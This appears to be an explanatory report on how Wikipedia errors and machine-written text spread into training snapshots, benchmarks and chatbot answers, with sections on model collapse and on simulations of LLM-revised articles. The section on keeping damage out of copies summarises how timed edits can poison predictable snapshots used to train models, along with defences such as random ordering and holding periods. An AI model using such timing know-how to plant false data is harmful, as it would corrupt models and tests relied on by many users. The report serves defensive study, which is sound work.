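If a model learns the false length, no one can correct it by editing a sentence, and the model may repeat the error until its developer retrains or replaces it.

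If a tester uses the May copy to write a benchmark question about the river's length, the error becomes the expected answer, and a model that answers 85 loses a point for as long as people use the test. That can be years. Researchers were still using FActScore's 2023 list of people in 2026.

A chatbot that searches the web may pick up the error within hours. Ross told Wiki Education's panel that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles targets for manipulation. The correction can spread just as fast, unless the search tool keeps using a stored copy of the page.

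| Where the false length is | What removes it | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | A revert | Three days in this example |
| Snapshot | Nothing, though the next snapshot is correct | As long as anyone keeps the file |
| Training set and model | A newer copy, then retraining | Often years |
| Benchmark | A corrected version of the test | As long as people use the old version |
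| Live search answer | A fresh look at the page | Until the search tool next fetches it |

### Keeping damage out of copies

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that copies made on a predictable schedule can preserve damage that editors later revert. The paper proposed two defences, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness after being told of it.

One defence is to copy the articles in a random order over a whole day. Editors of English Wikipedia took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the researchers estimate that a random order would protect nearly 90% of articles from someone trying to time an edit. It doesn't help with ordinary errors, because a false sentence that stays up for three days is as likely to fall into an irregular monthly copy as into a regular one.

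The other defence is to make the copy, hold it for a day, and add any reverts and corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that editors undo 50% of damage within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding the copy would cut the damage left after five minutes to a fifth. The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, which makes slow reverts look faster. The Phabricator analysis found that only 78% of reverts happened within two days.

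A developer can also choose, for each article, the newest version that has stood for some time. With a seven-day rule, the copy of 1 May would use the tributary's article from before the false edit. The rule has two drawbacks:

- It delays good edits too. If someone fixes a ten-year-old mistake on 29 April, the May copy brings the mistake back.
- A busy article may never go a week without an edit, so the developer would have to check how long each sentence has stood, which takes more work.

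Waiting also can't catch a plausible falsehood that no one questions, like the half of Magnus's invented claims about philosophers that editors left alone.

Version numbers make errors easier to trace. Every edit to a Wikipedia article creates a new version with its own number. If testers store that number with each question, others can open the exact text behind the answer and see whether editors have changed it since.

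The Foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, can also pass on the corrections. According to its *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, customers can receive a live stream of every update, deletion and change of visibility, or collect the changes in hourly batches. A search tool can use these to replace its copy of a page, and a benchmark's maintainers could use them to list the questions whose source text has changed. The developer of a trained model can only include the corrections in the next round of training.

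### Which defences are in use

Wikimedia provides version numbers and passes on corrections, but its free snapshots show little sign of the other defences. The public plan for the current system, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), mentions neither irregular timing nor a holding period.

Wikimedia Enterprise gives paying customers information they could use to hold back edits themselves. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a revert-risk score for each new version, which helps a customer decide whether to take the edit or wait for the next one. Other fields mark articles about breaking news, and new articles that no volunteer has reviewed in their first 90 days. But Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that these signals are not filters or judgements of good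 and bad edits. Customers have to set their own thresholds, and outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies do.

Some people who republish Wikipedia text date their copies. *Wikipedia Monthly*, published by omarkamali, for example, has offered dated copies since September 2025, and its January 2026 release covered 342 languages. A program can always take the latest copy, or request a particular month so that a test can be repeated. The date helps people trace where an error came from but doesn't remove the error from the copy.

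### Frozen copies from before ChatGPT

For some purposes, an old copy of Wikipedia is better than a new one, because articles from before ChatGPT, like those in *WETBench*, contain almost no text from language models. They may contain a little, since some people already had access to earlier models such as GPT-3. They also include articles that older bots generated from templates, and some machine translation.

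A copy's date can indicate who wrote the text, but not whether it is true. A frozen copy keeps every error in Wikipedia at the time, including any vandalism that editors had not yet removed. By December 2026, a copy from December 2022 also lacks four years of corrections and news. If a mayor left office in 2024, a test based on that copy would penalise a model for naming the successor and reward an out-of-date model.

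Frozen copies suit work in which the wording matters more than the latest facts:

- measuring how often a detector wrongly flags human writing;
- studying how people wrote before chatbots;
- training a model on human prose;
- testing facts that don't change, such as the date of a medieval battle, if someone checks disputed answers against the current article.

Copies of Wikipedia made before ChatGPT's release are a poor choice for overseeing a chatbot's answers about current events. They aren't fully independent of models trained on the same text, but ChatGPT and later chatbots can't have caused their mistakes, while they may have caused some of the mistakes in a copy made today.

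Anyone who relies on a frozen copy should keep the file. The description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, an archive of data about edits, explains that the Wikimedia Foundation deletes its snapshots after about six months. People can rebuild old versions of most articles from their public histories, but not those of articles that administrators have since deleted.

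### Model collapse

One reason to save human text is model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on the output of earlier models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes how generated text tends to leave out rare material, so the next model trains on less of it and generates even less.

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. Measure the heights of 100 people and fit a bell curve to them. Then draw 100 heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. The variance, which measures how spread out the heights are, comes out slightly too small each time, because the fit measures each height's distance from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. With *n* heights per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is

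$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people gradually disappear from the data.

Now suppose that a share *r* of the data in every round comes from the original measurements. If we ignore drift in the average, the expected variance stops falling at

$$\frac{(n-1)r}{1+(n-1)r}\,\sigma_0^2$$

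Keeping a tenth of the original heights holds the variance near 91%, and keeping a hundredth holds it near 50%. The number of original heights matters more than their share of the data, since ten among 10,000 preserve as much variance as ten among 100.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, a standard correction when estimating variance from *n* samples, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*. The average stays constant because in a few runs the variance grows very large before it shrinks.

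They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears *λ* times in the original text, the chance that the model still uses it after *k* rounds is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda/k}$$

After ten rounds, this guarantees a word that appeared 100 times a more than 99.99% chance of survival, but it guarantees a word that appeared five times only a 39% chance. The name of a minor river is therefore much more likely to disappear than the word "river".

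*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error in real language models besides the limited sample: the model may be unable to represent the full pattern in the data, and training may not find the best fit.

### Replacing data and adding to it

In the original experiments, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then trained each new version on text generated by the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the damage was limited. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. But later versions also began producing text that the original model would never have written.

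In that setup, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to the earlier data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth round one wrote "lovedk" instead of "loved". When they added data, later models did as well as the first or better.

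The larger training set was only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set of purely generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

The researchers explain the difference with a simple linear model. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much. If the data accumulate, round *i* supplies only a share 1/*i* of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share. The total is at most

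$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first round, however many rounds follow.

The experiment tested only whether later models stayed close to the first data set. It did not test whether they preserved human writing or facts, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, adding data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating too much generated data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

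Later papers seem to disagree about how much machine-written text is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% machine-written text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

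Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. Under one, a model has collapsed if extra data no longer helps as much as it should. Under another, it has collapsed only if its errors grow without limit, so a model can meet the first definition but not the second. In the example with heights, keeping one original height in a hundred prevents total collapse but still loses half the variance, so both sides could claim to be right.

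Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic version is unlikely because developers keep their old data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with children's stories, so the two papers are not independent. Still, Olmo 3's old copy of Wikipedia supports the claim that developers keep old data.

### What machine-written Wikipedia text does to tests and answers

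In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of language models on Wikipedia itself. They had GPT-4o-mini revise featured articles to find which words it uses more often, then tracked those words in articles from 2018 to 2025. They estimated that language models had influenced about 1% of the text in some subject categories. The estimate depends on which words are tracked, and it measures style, not errors. It is compatible with the higher shares that detectors have found among new articles.

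They then simulated what could happen to Flores, a widely used translation test made up of sentences from the English Wikipedia and human translations of them. They replaced the human translations in 11 languages with GPT-4o-mini's and scored other translation programs against both sets. The scores measure how closely a program's wording matches the reference translation. Two programs scored as follows on French.

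| Program | Score against human translations | Score against GPT-4o-mini's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook-NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 |

Neither program had changed, but the weaker one now scored well above the other. Scores rose in most other cases too, though a third program's French score fell slightly.

The simulation replaced every translation. If the effect is proportional to the share replaced, replacing only 1% would raise Facebook-NLLB's score by about 0.1 points, and the two programs would change places at about 16%. These are rough estimates, because the score is not a simple average over sentences.

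A second simulation tested whether rewritten articles are less useful to a chatbot that looks things up. The researchers took news articles from Wikinews, a Wikipedia sister site, had language models revise them, and asked more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the originals. GPT-4o-mini answered 75% correctly from memory. The table shows its average accuracy over questions from 2020 to 2024 when it could also read retrieved passages or the whole article.

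| Version of the articles | Correct with retrieved passages | Correct with the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84.5% | 93.2% |

The revisions mostly did harm by leaving out information. One article said that NASA had released a pallet of old batteries from the International Space Station on 11 March 2021. The revised version said only "March 2021", so the chatbot could no longer pick the right day. No sentence in the revision was false, so a check for errors would have found nothing wrong.

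Gemini 3 lost less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so newer models may do less damage. The instruction was also very loose, just to revise the text. No editor reviewed the result, and a careful one might have put the date back.

### What a small machine-written share threatens

Machine-written text makes up about 1% of Wikipedia, and that share is very unlikely to cause model collapse. Nearly all the human text is still there, and developers can keep using old copies. The average effect on a large test should also be small. If rewriting every article lowers a chatbot's score by five percentage points, rewriting one in a hundred lowers it by about 0.05 points.

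Averages are a poor guide to any particular fact, though. If a chatbot drops Wikipedia's only mention of a minor river's length, or gets it wrong, a model can't learn the right figure from the rest of Wikipedia. Rare facts like this appear in few other places where the model could learn them.

The machine-written share can also be much higher in the part of Wikipedia that someone uses. A test built from new articles would include more machine-written text than one built from the whole encyclopedia. WikiVault supplied 27% of the Korean edition's new text, so in a translation test built only from that text, the machine-written share could exceed the 16% at which the two French programs would swap ranks.

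Wikipedia also differs from the experiments in which old and new data accumulate. When an editor pastes a chatbot's version over an existing paragraph, the human-written text disappears from the next snapshot and survives only in the page history. A developer who downloads each new snapshot and deletes the previous one is therefore gradually replacing data rather than accumulating it. Keeping the older snapshots avoids this, but wherever two versions disagree, the developer then has to decide whether the newer one corrected an error or introduced one.
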